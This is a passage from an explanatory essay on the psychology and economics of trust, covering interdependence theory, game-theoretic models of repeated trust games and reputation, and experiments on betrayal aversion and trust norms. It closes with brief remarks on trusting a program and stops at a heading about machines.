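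Gottman's evidence comes from couples. According to Razin and Feigh, a higher index went with greater emotional attunement and lower physiological arousal in the trustor. It also went with less negativity and more openness in the trustee when couples told the story of their relationship. The Gottman Institute's *What Makes Love Last* quotes Gottman as saying that the index and a similar one for betrayal together predict how happy a marriage is. These findings show that the index is related to how well couples get on, but not that it measures trust in particular, since happy couples are likely to be calmer and more open whatever the reason for their happiness.

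The formula itself also gives grounds for doubt because it leaves out the trustee's payoffs and the trustor's beliefs. The index stays at .50 whether the trustee stands to gain $20 or $20,000 by betrayal, and two trustors facing the same payoffs get the same score even if only one of them thinks her partner is honest.

In the standard trust game, the index only restates the break-even chance of honesty. A trustor who cares only about her average winnings should trust if the chance that the trustee is honest is above this break-even point, which is 10/20, or .50, in the original game and 14/20, or .70, with the outside offer. The index is 1 minus the break-even point in both cases, as it must be whenever declining pays the trustor the same whatever the trustee would have done. The index can add information only when her outcome from declining depends on what the trustee would have done, for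 instance if she would regret declining on learning that he was honest.

### Can anyone observe a transformation?

The three kinds of control face a similar objection. The trustor's four payoffs determine the three controls and her average payoff, and vice versa. The controls make a situation easier to describe and compare with others, but on their own they don't allow any prediction that the payoff table doesn't.

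The theory's new predictions have to come from the transformation, but researchers risk using it to explain any choice after the fact. They can say that a trustee who returns the money gave weight to the trustor's gain and that one who keeps it did not. To avoid this circular reasoning, they need to infer the transformation from one situation and test it in another. A trustee who honours trust in the $40 game because he gives the trustor's gain a fixed weight must have a *w* of at least 1, so he should also honour it in Kreps's game. If many people honoured trust in the $40 game but betrayed it in Kreps's, that explanation would be wrong. This test depends on the transformation, because the untransformed payoffs predict betrayal in both games.

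Borden doubted that researchers could measure the given payoffs. Kelley had asked 96 students to rate events in a relationship twice, once supposing that the partner had no preference and once supposing that the partner had a clear one. Borden objected that these were two different given situations, not one situation before and after a transformation. The experimenter sets the given payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but nobody sets them in a real relationship. People's tastes also change. A man who began going to the opera to please his wife may now love it, so going is no longer a sacrifice.

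Yovetich and Rusbult (1994) looked for evidence of the process beyond people's final choices. They asked people to recall a time when their partner had hurt them, and to say both what they had considered doing and what they did. In another study, they gave people either limited or unlimited time to respond to an imagined offence, on the theory that a rushed person has no time to get past the first impulse.

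Chen, Chittam and Williamson (2024), in *Are there cross-cultural differences in the transformation of motivation process*, repeated both studies in the United States and Thailand. They suspected that Thais, who grow up in a less individualistic culture, would have less selfish first impulses and so less to overcome. In the recall study, 187 people rated eight destructive responses, such as doing something equally unpleasant in return, for a total score between 8 and 40. Their average score was 17.8 for what they had considered doing and 14.3 for what they had done. The drop was 4.6 points among Americans and 2.6 among Thais, but this difference was not statistically significant. From the two studies, the researchers concluded that people in both countries transform their motives to about the same extent.

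The recall study is weak evidence because people may prefer to remember themselves as having overcome a nasty impulse. Time pressure gives better evidence because the experimenter controls it. Wieselquist and colleagues report that extra time made responses more constructive only in situations that called for a transformation. If rushed people were simply careless, extra time should have affected responses in the other situations too.

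Eye movements provide a more direct measure. *Manipulating attention facilitates cooperation* recorded where players looked on a screen showing both players' payoffs before they chose. Players who spent more of the time looking at the other player's payoffs rather than their own cooperated more. This is consistent with cooperators weighing the partner's gain, but a player may also look at her partner's payoffs to predict his choice, and her gaze would look the same in either case.

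## Trust as a calculated bet: the game-theoretic account

Interdependence theorists explain a trustee's honesty by what he has come to care about. Game theorists mostly began by assuming that he cares only about his own payoff, and asked how much trust was still possible. From the early 1980s, the sociologist James Coleman and the economists Partha Dasgupta and David Kreps developed the view that trusting someone is a bet on what he will choose to do, and that the bet is sensible when his own interests make him likely to honour the trust. The political theorist Russell Hardin later based his definition of trust on the same idea.

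In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, a lecture from 1981–82, Coleman illustrated the idea with a story from merchant banking. One Friday afternoon a Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros, a London bank. A shipyard in Amsterdam had repaired one of his ships and would not release it without £200,000 in cash, and a weekend's delay would cost him at least £20,000. The manager sent a telex to a bank in Amsterdam, which promised the yard its money within minutes. Nobody signed anything, and the manager later called such decisions "the banker's usual gamble".

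### Four conditions

Razin and Feigh name the four conditions that the payoffs of the two-option trust game satisfy. Exposure means the trustor does worse if she is betrayed than if she declines to trust, and improvement means she does better if her trust is honoured. Temptation means the trustee gains more by betraying trust than by honouring it, and mutual gain means he does better by honouring it than he would if she declined.

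Without exposure, she could safely send the money to anyone, and without improvement, she would have no reason to send it. If there were no temptation, even a selfish trustee would return the $20. Mutual gain means that an honest trustee also benefits from her trust, so both of them miss out on a gain when she declines. These conditions describe her problem but do not determine whether she should send the money.

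### When the bet is worth taking

Coleman's answer was that she should reason like anyone deciding whether to place a bet. Let *p* be the chance that the trustee proves trustworthy, *L* what she loses if he does not, and *G* what she gains if he does. If she neither likes nor dislikes risk for its own sake, she should trust when her expected gain exceeds her expected loss:

- *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*
- *p* / (1 − *p*) > *L* / *G*
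- *p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

The second line is Coleman's own version of the rule. In the trust game, *L* and *G* are both 10, so the break-even point is again .50. If Hambros expected to earn £10,000 from the shipowner's future business, it stood to lose twenty times what it could gain, so the manager had to be a little over 95% sure of repayment.

In practice the manager knew the loss exactly, had a vague idea of the gain, and could only estimate the probability. Coleman thought the probability is often the least certain of the three, which explains why bankers put so much effort into gathering information. They want an estimate far enough above or below the threshold that a small error would not change the decision.

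A trustor can also rely on someone else's estimate. In another of Coleman's examples, a farmer's hay baler broke as rain was approaching. A neighbour fetched a second farmer, who had never met the first but baled his whole field for the price of the petrol. Coleman supposed that the second farmer expected help in return some day, and that he relied on the neighbour's judgement of the first farmer. If that judgement was wrong, the neighbour would lose only some credibility. Hambros took a bigger risk for the shipowner, because it would owe the Amsterdam bank £200,000 if he didn't pay.

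The rule does not include the trustee's temptation, which can matter only by changing *p*. Sato (1999), in *Trust and Communication*, objected that Coleman's model does not explain why the trustor is uncertain. If she knows that the trustee is selfish and what he stands to gain, she can work out what he will do. One answer, from Raub (2017) in *Rational Models*, is that she may not know his real payoffs. Some trustees would feel so bad about keeping the $40 that it is worth less to them than an honest $20. If a share *p* of trustees are like this and the rest are selfish, we can derive Coleman's threshold from the game instead of assuming it.

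### A single encounter

If the trustor knows that the trustee is selfish, she can predict by backward induction that he will keep the $40. She therefore declines the bet, and both finish with $10 when they could have had $20 each.

A promise from him would not help. Game theorists call a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own. The trust game has Nash equilibria in which she declines and he sincerely plans to return the money up to half the time if she ever sends it. The plan costs him nothing because she never sends the money. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, subgame perfection, which requires each player's plan to be the best one from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never reach. His plan fails because he would drop it once he had the $40.

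The players could sign a contract instead. *The Trust Paradox* (James, 2001), a survey of economists' attempts to solve the problem, sets out when this works. With the payoffs used here, a court would have to fine the trustee more than $20 for betrayal, and watching him would have to cost the trustor less than $10. But a court can punish betrayal only if someone can prove it, and if suing would cost the trustor more than it is worth, the trustee can expect her not to sue. Raub adds that anyone who explains trust by pointing to courts still has to explain why people cooperated to set up the courts.

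### Playing again

Repetition can give the trustee a reason to be honest even without a court. In Kreps's model, the same two players repeat the trust game, and after each round there is a fixed probability *q* that they play another. The trustor trusts in the first round and keeps trusting unless the trustee betrays her, after which she never trusts him again.

A round that may never happen is worth less to him than one that is certain. The next round counts for *q* times its payoff, the one after that for *q*², and so on. His two options are therefore worth:

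- Always honour: 20 + 20*q* + 20*q*² + … = 20 / (1 − *q*)
- Betray now: 40 + 10*q* + 10*q*² + … = 40 + 10*q* / (1 − *q*)

He does at least as well by honouring if:

- 20 / (1 − *q*) ≥ 40 + 10*q* / (1 − *q*)
- 20 ≥ 40(1 − *q*) + 10*q* (multiplying both sides by 1 − *q*)
- 20 ≥ 40 − 30*q*
- *q* ≥ 20/30, or two thirds

Missing out on two games would cancel his gain from one betrayal, and at a continuation probability of two thirds he can expect exactly two more on average. Waiting to betray her later does not help him, because he faces the same choice in every round. Her threat to decline further games is also credible. Once he has betrayed her, he has nothing left to lose and would betray her again, so she does best to decline.

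In general, the condition is *q* ≥ (T − R) / (T − P), where T is the trustee's payoff from betrayal, R is his payoff from honouring trust and P is his payoff when the truster declines to trust him. The same formula applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma, with T, R and P as usually defined in that game, if both players cooperate until one defects and both defect from then on. Payoffs of 40, 20 and 10 again give a threshold of two thirds, but both players have to meet the condition because both are tempted to defect.

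Other payoffs make cooperation easier. In the University of Michigan Press's description of a book of experiments on the game, each prisoner gets 1 if both keep silent, −1 if both confess and 2 if he alone confesses. The required probability is then (2 − 1) / (2 + 1), or one third.

A trustor can lower the requirement by taking a smaller share. If she asks for only $15 back, an honest trustee keeps $25, and the condition becomes (40 − 25) / (40 − 10), or one half. James describes a model by the economists Klein and Leffler in which buyers similarly pay more than it costs to make good products, and the seller stays honest to keep the extra profit.

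Never trusting again is a harsh punishment, particularly when the trustor cannot see exactly what the trustee did. An honest seller may send a vase that breaks in the post. Raub explains that the trustor should then withhold trust occasionally, since permanent punishment would end good relationships over bad luck and too much leniency would invite betrayal. In the game above, a trustor who declines only once before forgiving cannot deter a selfish trustee, because he gains 20 from betraying her and loses at most 10. If she declines for three rounds before trusting him again, he stays honest when *q* is at least about .81.

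Even a high continuation probability does not guarantee trust. If the truster expects the trustee to betray her every time, and he expects her never to trust him, neither can gain by changing alone, so permanent distrust is also an equilibrium. The folk theorem shows that a game with a high enough continuation probability has many equilibria, including some in which the players trust only in certain rounds. Both players would prefer constant trust, but they still have to arrive at it, perhaps by talking or by following a familiar rule.

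### Reputation among strangers

A trustee may be honest with people he will never meet again if they know how he has treated others. Kreps considered a trustee who meets a new trustor in every round. Each trustor knows the trustee's whole record and declines to trust him if he has ever betrayed anyone. The trustee faces the same losses as before, so the two-thirds condition does not change.

Kreps extended the argument to firms, whose names outlast the people who run them. *Kreps (1990)* (2010), a set of online notes on his essay about corporate culture, describes a seller who buys a name, trades under it for one period and then sells it for what he paid. Nobody will buy the name if he has abused it. In the trust game, he gains $20 by betraying trust, so he has reason to stay honest if he can sell the name for more than that. This works only if there is always another buyer. If everyone knew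 who the last owner would be, they would expect him to cheat, and the name would be worth nothing to him or any earlier owner.

Reputation of this kind also requires people to report what happened. Raub points out that a customer who writes a review spends her own time while everyone else benefits, so she may not bother. Reports can also be mistaken, or malicious, for example when a trustor doesn't want her competitors to find a good supplier. Cooperation is harder to sustain when strangers have no record to consult. In a model by the economist Michihiro Kandori, which James summarises, only fear of contagion can then sustain it. A player who meets a cheat stops cooperating with everyone, and so do the people she meets afterwards, until nobody cooperates.

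### How honest people make dishonest ones behave

All these arguments fail if the players know when the game will end. In a ten-round game, a selfish trustee would betray the trustor in the last round, so the trustor will not trust him then, whatever he did in the ninth. The trustee therefore has no reason to be honest in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

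A small number of honest people can stop this unravelling. Suppose a quarter of trustees are honest and always return the $20, while the others care only about money. The trustor cannot tell them apart. In a single game she would decline, because the probability of meeting an honest trustee is .25, below her threshold of .50. Now suppose the same two people play exactly twice.

In the second round, every dishonest trustee betrays, so the truster should trust only if she thinks at that point that the trustee has at least a .50 chance of being honest.

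In the first round, a dishonest trustee must decide whether to imitate an honest one. If all the dishonest trustees betrayed her at once, anyone who honoured her trust would prove himself honest, and she would trust him again. Imitation would then earn a dishonest trustee 20 + 40 = 60, compared with 40 + 10 = 50 for immediate betrayal. But if they all imitated, she would learn nothing from having her trust honoured. She would still put the chance that he was honest at .25 and would decline to trust him again, so imitation would earn only 20 + 10 = 30. In equilibrium, some dishonest trustees therefore imitate and others betray her immediately.

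Suppose that three of twelve trustees are honest and nine are not. If three of the dishonest trustees imitate the honest ones, six trustees honour the truster's trust, and half of these are honest. When her trust is honoured, her estimate of the probability that the trustee is honest rises from .25 to .50, which makes trusting and declining equally good for her in the second round. A dishonest trustee must therefore imitate with probability one third.

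She must in turn leave him indifferent, or he would always imitate or never do so. If she trusts again with probability *t* after he has honoured her trust, then:

- Betraying at once earns him 40 + 10 = 50
- Imitating earns him 20 + 40*t* + 10(1 − *t*) = 30 + 30*t*

The two are equal when *t* is two thirds. The minimum continuation probability is also two thirds, because in both cases he gives up 20 now for a chance of 30 more in the next round.

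Six of the twelve trustees honour her trust in the first round, so her chance of having it honoured is exactly .50 and she can reasonably begin by trusting. If slightly more than a quarter of trustees were honest, she would definitely prefer to trust. This works without anyone choosing at random if a third of the dishonest trustees always imitate the honest ones and the rest never do.

Every extra round halves the share of honest trustees the trustor needs, from a half to a quarter to an eighth. With eight rounds, one honest trustee in 256 is enough. If one in ten is honest, all trustees honour trust for the first four rounds. Some dishonest ones begin to betray in the fifth, and from the sixth the trustor sometimes refuses to trust. After the first betrayal or refusal, the trustor never trusts again. Raub describes the same three phases and notes that the first lasts longer when trusting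 is less risky for the trustor, there are more rounds, or more trustees are honest.

Dasgupta (1988), in *Trust as a Commodity*, treats reputation as a capital asset in which honest and dishonest people both invest. Both may behave honestly, though for different reasons, so it is hard to infer honesty from good conduct while there is still something to gain from it. In the two-round game, a trustor who gets her $20 back has only an even chance of having dealt with an honest person.

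### Camerer and Weigelt's experiment

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested whether real people play this way. One player chose whether to lend money, and if they did, the other chose whether to repay or renege. Each game lasted eight periods. Borrowers usually earned more by reneging, but the experimenters set a small chance that a borrower would earn more by repaying. The theory predicted that borrowers with the usual payoffs would repay in the early periods and renege increasingly often later.

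After many repetitions of the eight-period game, the players did roughly this, although borrowers repaid more often and for longer than the theory predicted. Camerer and Weigelt showed that this would be rational if lenders added .17 to the probability, set by the experimenters, that a borrower would prefer to repay. They called this addition a "homemade" prior. The idea is plausible, since lenders may well have thought that some people repay out of decency whatever the payoffs. But the researchers inferred the .17 from the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

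Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, repeated the game and got similar results with the original payoffs. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, however, behaviour shifted in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction. Homemade priors like Camerer and Weigelt's could not explain the shift, and the size of prior that fitted the first experiment did not fit the second.

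The theory makes an odd prediction about such changes. If betrayal paid $70 in the two-round game instead of $40, the trustor would have to trust again with probability 50/60, or .83, to keep a dishonest trustee indifferent. She should therefore trust more when he is more tempted to betray her, which few people would do. The experiments support the general claim that people behave well to protect a reputation that will soon be useful, but they give much less support to the exact probabilities the theory predicts.

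### Encapsulated interest

In these models, the trustor estimates *p* from the trustee's character and his stake in the future. Hardin (2002), in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, emphasised the trustee's stake and called trust of this kind "encapsulated interest". The trustor trusts the trustee because she thinks he values their relationship and wants it to continue, which gives him a reason of his own to take her interests into account.

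Trust in Hardin's sense requires more than shared interests. Two strangers in a lifeboat both want it to stay afloat, so each can expect the other to bail, but neither bails for the other's sake or to preserve the relationship. A commuter who watches a fellow passenger's bag every morning is closer to Hardin's idea, especially if he hopes she will watch his tomorrow. The repeated trust game is a simple model of this situation, in which a higher continuation probability gives the players more future interaction to protect.

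Hardin's account fits the traveller at the station less well. She will probably never see the man beside her again, so he has no relationship with her to preserve. If she is right to leave her suitcase with him, it must be for another reason, such as his character or the security camera. Hardin described encapsulated interest as one of the most important and common reasons for thinking someone trustworthy, which allows for others.

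### The paradox of trust

Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. Economists explain trust by finding incentives for honesty, so stronger incentives should produce more of it. But incentives that work perfectly remove the vulnerability that trust requires, which James calls the paradox of trust. If betrayal carries a certain fine of $25, a selfish trustee is sure to return the $20, and the trustor risks nothing by sending the money. Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, cites Hardin's example of someone holding a gun to another person's head. The gunman is so certain of what his victim wants that trust is not involved.

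The economist Oliver Williamson accepted the conclusion. He considered "calculative trust" a contradiction in terms and reserved the word "trust" for a few personal relationships that calculation would damage. On his view, Hambros did not trust the shipowner at all. His position is consistent, but James objects that changing the name does not explain why people also take risks on partners who have no incentive to be honest.

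A better reply is that incentives seldom guarantee that the trustee will be honest. The threshold in the trust game is .50, so a trustor who puts the chance of honesty at .80 has good reason to send her $10 but may still lose it. In the two-round game, half of all trustees betray the trustor at the first opportunity. She can also lose when the game is repeated, because she may misjudge how likely the trustee thinks another round is or how badly he needs $40 today. The paradox therefore applies only when she is certain, and Hardin already concedes in his example of the gunman that certainty leaves no room for trust.

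On this account, as incentives grow stronger, trusting behaviour becomes more common but leaves the trustor less vulnerable. Partly for this reason, some later models measure trust by how rarely the trustor checks on her partner.

James separates "trust as prudence", which rests on the other party's incentives, from "trust as hope", which people show when those incentives favor betrayal. A trustor who thinks that only 30% of trustees are honest can expect $6 from trusting and $10 from declining. Under Coleman's rule, she makes a mistake if she trusts anyway, but many people in experiments trust partners who have an incentive to betray them.

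Incentives may also weaken the honesty that this hope depends on. James describes a model by Bohnet, Frey and Huck in which people's preferences change over time in response to the law. In the model, weak enforcement encourages people to prefer being trustworthy, but moderate enforcement crowds out that preference. A fine too small to deter selfish trustees could therefore leave the trustor worse off than no fine, because it would reduce the number of honest trustees.

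## Trust as a social norm and an emotion: why people depart from the calculation

If both players in a single, anonymous trust game care only about their own money, the trustor should send nothing, but most real trustors send something. Some psychologists and experimental economists attribute this to a social norm that makes people feel they ought to trust a stranger. They also point to emotions, which can encourage or discourage trust. People feel uneasy about refusing to trust someone, but they also dread being betrayed more than losing the same amount by chance.

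### What strangers send and return

Berg and colleagues ran their investment game with 32 pairs of students at the University of Minnesota. The procedure was double-blind, so not even the experimenters knew which student had made which decision. Thirty of the 32 trustors sent money, and five sent the whole $10. The average amount sent was $5.16. *Gender and Culture* (Croson and Buchan, 1999) reports that trustees returned $4.66 on average, so trustors lost about 50 cents on average.

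Of the 28 trustees whose partners had sent more than $1, twelve returned $1 or nothing, and another twelve returned more than their partner had sent. The prediction that players would send and return nothing was wrong for nearly all the trustors but about right for two fifths of these trustees.

Berg and colleagues then gave a new group of players a report of what the first 32 pairs had done. Trustors sent slightly more than before ($5.36 on average), even though the report showed that many trustees had kept the money, and they got back $6.46. The increase in the amount sent was small enough to be due to chance. But trustees matched their repayments more closely to what their partners had sent, perhaps because the report gave them an idea of what people like them usually do.

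Croson and Buchan found more direct signs of a norm when they ran the game with 186 students in China, Japan, Korea and the United States. They asked trustees how obligated they felt to return at least as much as their partner had sent, and 57% of the women and 24% of the men answered "extremely obligated". Women also returned a larger share of their money (37% against 29%), but men and women did not differ reliably in how much they sent. Trustees of both sexes returned a larger share when the trustor had sent more, as if they felt more obligated when they were trusted more.

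Johnson and Mislin's *Trust games* (2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 players. In these games, according to *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024), trustors sent an average of 50% of their money and trustees returned 37% of what they had available. When the experimenter triples the money sent, a trustor breaks even if she gets back a third of the tripled amount. A return of 37% would give her about $1.11 for every dollar she sent, so trusting a stranger roughly breaks even.

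Players in Africa sent less than players in North America, while North Americans and Europeans sent similar amounts on average (52% and 54%). Trustors also sent less when their partner was simulated, or when the experimenters paid out only at random. *Trust games* found no significant effect of the double-blind procedure, which counts against the idea that people send money mainly to impress the experimenter.

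### Caring about the other player's outcome

The economist Ernst Fehr explains such behaviour by social preferences, meaning that people care about other players' payoffs or intentions as well as their own money. In a model that he published with Klaus Schmidt in 1999, people dislike inequality, whether they are behind or ahead. If a player gets *x* and the partner gets *y*, the outcome is worth this much to the player:

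- *x* − *a*(*y* − *x*) if the partner gets more
- *x* − *b*(*x* − *y*) if the player gets more

A trustee who holds $40 can return $20, which is worth 20 to him because the shares are equal, or keep everything, which is worth 40 − 40*b*. He returns the money if *b* is at least one half. The same preferences make the trustor more cautious, because if he betrays her, she has nothing while he has $40, which is worth −40*a* to her instead of 0.

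Fehr later defined trust as the behaviour of placing resources at someone's disposal in the expectation that this will serve one's own goals. He argued, according to Ordóñez-Pinilla and Barbosa, that attitudes to risk cannot explain this behaviour without social preferences. To test this, researchers must separate a trustor's dislike of risk from her feelings about the person who might let her down.

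### The price of betrayal

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, used a trust game in which both players got $10 if the trustor declined to trust. If she trusted the trustee and he honoured her trust, they got $15 each. If he betrayed her, she got $8 and he got $22. She stood to lose $2 or gain $5, so by Coleman's rule she should trust if the chance of his honouring her trust is above 2/7, or about .29.

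Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked the trustor how high the chance of meeting an honest trustee would have to be before she would take the risk, rather than whether she wanted to trust. They called her answer her minimum acceptable probability. Trustees chose what they would do if trusted. If the share of honest trustees in the room was at least as high as her answer, her own trustee's choice decided the payoffs. Otherwise she got the safe $10. She had no reason to overstate this probability, because she might then miss a gamble she would have liked.

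Other participants gave their minimum for gambles with the same payoffs, in which a draw from an urn replaced the trustee's choice. In one version, the risky dictator game, the draw also decided the payoff of a second person, who had no say.

| Version | What decides the outcome | Is a second person affected? | Average minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lottery | Chance | No | .37 |
| Risky dictator game | Chance | Yes | .32 |
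| Trust game | The second person | Yes | .54 |

A trustor's opinion of human nature should not affect her answer, because she states only the lowest odds she would accept. Dislike of risk should raise this minimum in all three versions. Generosity towards the other person, or resentment at ending up with less, should matter as much in the risky dictator game as in the trust game, since the payoffs are identical. The difference between .54 and .32 is therefore the extra probability people require when a person, rather than chance, could cause the loss. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attributed it to betrayal aversion.

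To express the premium in dollars, suppose a bad outcome carries an extra cost of *c* on top of the $2 loss. A trustor who otherwise cares only about her average winnings then needs a probability of (2 + *c*) / (7 + *c*). An answer of .32 implies an extra cost of about 35 cents, and an answer of .54 implies about $3.87. On these assumptions, betrayal adds roughly $3.50 to the cost of losing $2.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledged that other feelings could produce the same gap. The trustor may dislike giving up control, misjudging someone, putting a stranger in an awkward position, or owing her winnings to a stranger's kindness. Bohnet and Zeckhauser favored betrayal aversion as the explanation because employers in other experiments paid to punish workers who had accepted a generous wage and then shirked. This shows that betrayal makes people angry, but not that they take that anger into account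 when deciding whether to trust.

In *Betrayal aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues ran a similar comparison in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and again people generally demanded better odds to trust a person than to bet on chance. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* puts the difference at 10 to 20 percentage points in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil.

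Tang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Betrayal is worse than loss during cooperation*, used ordinary choices instead of minimum probabilities. Participants could keep a small stake or risk it, knowing the odds, for a chance to double it or lose half. They took the risk less often when losing meant a partner took the money. They also rated a loss to a partner as more unpleasant than an impersonal one, and a success with a partner as more pleasant. In the paper's statistical model, betrayal accounted for more of the reluctance than the financial loss did, though the model needed further justification, according to the journal's assessment.

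A biological account of this fear has weaker support. In 2005, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that people sent significantly more in a trust game after a nasal spray containing the hormone oxytocin. Brain imaging later suggested that the hormone reduced the fear of betrayal. But Nave and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that other researchers had trouble replicating the effect, and many have since abandoned the idea that oxytocin alone explains trust. Trust is complicated enough that any claim of a single biological cause deserves caution.

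### Trust as an obligation

The psychologist David Dunning and his colleagues found that people trust strangers more than the odds justify, even though a strong dislike of betrayal should have the opposite effect. In their version of the game, the trustor has $5 and can keep it or give it to a partner. If she gives it, the partner receives $20 and either returns $10 or keeps everything. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, describes two studies in which trustors also estimated the chance that their partner would repay them, and stated the chance of winning they would need before gambling $5 to get $10 in a lottery.

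| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of repayment that trustors expected | 45% | 59% |
| Average chance of winning they needed in a lottery | 62% | 75% |
| Trustors who should have trusted, by their own two answers | 30% | 30% |
| Trustors who did trust | 64% | 56% |
| Trustees who repaid | 79% | 90% |

About twice as many people chose to trust as their own answers justified. *The evolution of trust and trustworthiness*, a 2020 paper, similarly notes that many people who trust in such games would refuse an equivalent lottery.

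Dunning and colleagues think that people feel obliged to respect their partner. Keeping the $5 implies that the partner is dishonest, which seems rude when the partner has done nothing to deserve it. To test this, they told some trustors that the partner would have to decide by flipping a coin. This slightly improved the odds of repayment, but the share who handed over the money fell from 67% to 44%. Participants said that keeping the money was less impolite and disrespectful when a coin would decide, and these judgements statistically accounted for the drop.

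Trustors were more likely to give the money if keeping it would make them feel tense, anxious or guilty. Across several studies, this discomfort explained 13% of the variation in trust, while the expected chance of repayment explained 9%, the pleasure of giving 6% and tolerance for risk 0.3%. Of those who trusted, 41% said they did not want to or had mixed feelings, but only 18% said they should not or had mixed feelings about whether they should. Dunning and colleagues think the norm produces both the discomfort and the behaviour, so the figures do not show that guilt itself makes people trust.

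Trustors do not seem to be trying to earn a good reputation either. They trusted just as often when their decision was completely private, although trustees repaid less often in that condition. When asked why they had given away money they hardly expected to get back, trustors most often answered that it was only $5. They had no answer when reminded that they had refused to gamble the same $5 on a lottery.

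### The same payoffs in a different game

Dunning and colleagues also tested whether the payoffs alone explain trust. In an unpublished pair of studies, 121 and then 97 students played a trust game and what the researchers called a Prisoner's Dilemma, ten to fifteen minutes apart. The payoffs were the same in both:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant declines** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
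| **Participant takes the risk** | 10, 10 | 0, 15 |

In the trust game the participant moved first, while in the other game both players moved at once, choosing between options with neutral names such as "Up" and "Down". In the trust game 63% and 56% of students took the risk, compared with 31% and 36% in the other. Students were somewhat more hopeful about their partners in the trust game, but the researchers calculated that this explained only part of the difference. When the experimenters told the students that the two situations were essentially the same, many looked puzzled and went back through their questionnaires.

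As Dunning and colleagues admit, the second game was not a true Prisoner's Dilemma, because a participant could not gain by exploiting a cooperative partner. Greed therefore cannot explain why so few took the risk, which makes the result more striking in one way. But the order of moves may matter for a reason other than politeness, because only a partner who moves second knows that someone has trusted him and can repay the favour.

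A separate group of people said the simultaneous game reminded them of chess, poker and roulette, while the trust game reminded them of helping a colleague, doing a favour or giving a birthday present. Deutsch used the Prisoner's Dilemma to study trust, but people may not think of it as a situation that calls for trust.

### Insult and betrayal

The coin-flip result is hard to reconcile with betrayal aversion. A coin cannot betray anyone, so replacing the partner's choice with a coin flip should have made people more willing to take the risk. Dunning and colleagues also found that people expected to feel betrayed if their partner kept the money, but how betrayed they expected to feel did not predict whether they trusted the partner.

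Differences in how the researchers put the question may explain the conflict. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trustors named a minimum for a whole room of trustees, and Tang and colleagues' participants knew the odds before each choice. A person who declines because the odds are 30% is hardly insulting anyone. Dunning's trustors could not give that reason, and had to say yes or no to one particular partner. Perhaps people feel both the fear of betrayal and the duty to be respectful, and the duty is stronger when refusing would be a judgement on somebody's character, though this is a conjecture.

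### How the calculated view can reply

Someone who thinks of trust as a bet can accept most of these findings but dispute what they mean. One objection is that money sent to a stranger may be a gift rather than a bet. Kovacs and colleagues had 7,236 people in Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States play a trust game and a dictator game. How much a person gave away in the dictator game was the best predictor of how much they sent in the trust game, explaining 13% of the variation. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's risky dictator game, 28% of participants accepted odds worse than break-even, presumably because the gamble was certain to benefit the other person.

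Dunning and colleagues doubt that generosity explains much. When they offered people a bet that would also pay a stranger $10 if it won, people were no more willing to take it than an ordinary bet. They also cite smaller studies in which trust and giving in a dictator game were unrelated, and a study of Austrian children who could give away a bag of toys. About 70% of ten-year-olds and 27% of kindergarteners gave a bag to a child who could return two. When the other child could return nothing, only 27% of ten-year-olds and 17% of kindergarteners gave. Kovacs and colleagues' sample is far larger and more representative than those in the smaller studies, so generosity probably accounts for some of the money people send. But it cannot easily explain the coin-flip result, because a generous person has the same reason to give whether or not a coin decides.

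Trust also depends on what people expect to get back. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, found that the return people expected explained most of the variation in how much they sent, while kindness explained less. However, anyone who sends more can naturally expect more back, so Kovacs and colleagues asked everybody what they would expect in return for the same amount. Expectations still predicted how much people sent, though less well than generosity did.

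People may also trust because they have a sense of how others behave that is more accurate than their stated estimates, but that they cannot put into a percentage. In Dunning's two studies, 79% and 90% of trustees repaid, so a trustor who gave $5 could expect to get back $7.90 or $9. But that sense would have to differ between games, because only 29% of Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trustees were honest.

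Finally, trust in the laboratory may be a habit from ordinary life, where people usually meet again and others hear how they behaved. A student who has learned that trusting people generally works out may not consider that this game is anonymous and happens once. This is probably the best defense of the calculated view, since it doesn't require people to consciously expect repayment and it explains why they struggle to give their reasons. Dunning and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, suggesting that a community may benefit from a norm of trust that its members learn as children and follow without knowing why. On both accounts, incentives may explain where the norm came from, but someone who follows it may not be calculating.

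The coin-flip experiment is still the hardest result to explain if trust is a calculation. A trustor who was judging her chances should have been at least as willing to rely on the coin as on the person. Habit could explain the result only if it applied just when a person's character was in question, and such a habit is hard to distinguish from a norm.

### A trustee that cannot take offence

Suppose the trustee is a program, and the trustor believes it has no feelings to hurt and no intentions towards her. She can refuse to trust it without being rude, so she has one less reason to take the risk. But it cannot betray her, so losing money to it should feel no worse than losing by chance.

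The net effect should therefore depend on whether she knows the odds. If she knows that the program repays 40% of the time, Bohnet and Zeckhauser's averages imply that she should take the risk, because people required only 32% from chance. She should refuse a person with the same record, because people required 54% from a person. If nobody tells her the odds and she has to say yes or no, Dunning's results suggest that she will trust the program less often than a person, just as people trusted less often when a coin replaced their partner's judgement.

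Both predictions assume that she thinks of the program as she would a coin. She may instead feel awkward about refusing a polite assistant, or blame the company that runs it. Bohnet and Zeckhauser note that the law treats intentional wrongs more severely than accidental ones. If the program keeps her money because of a programming error, her loss is accidental, but if its owner designed it to keep the money, she can feel betrayed by the owner.

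## The case that these accounts apply to machines

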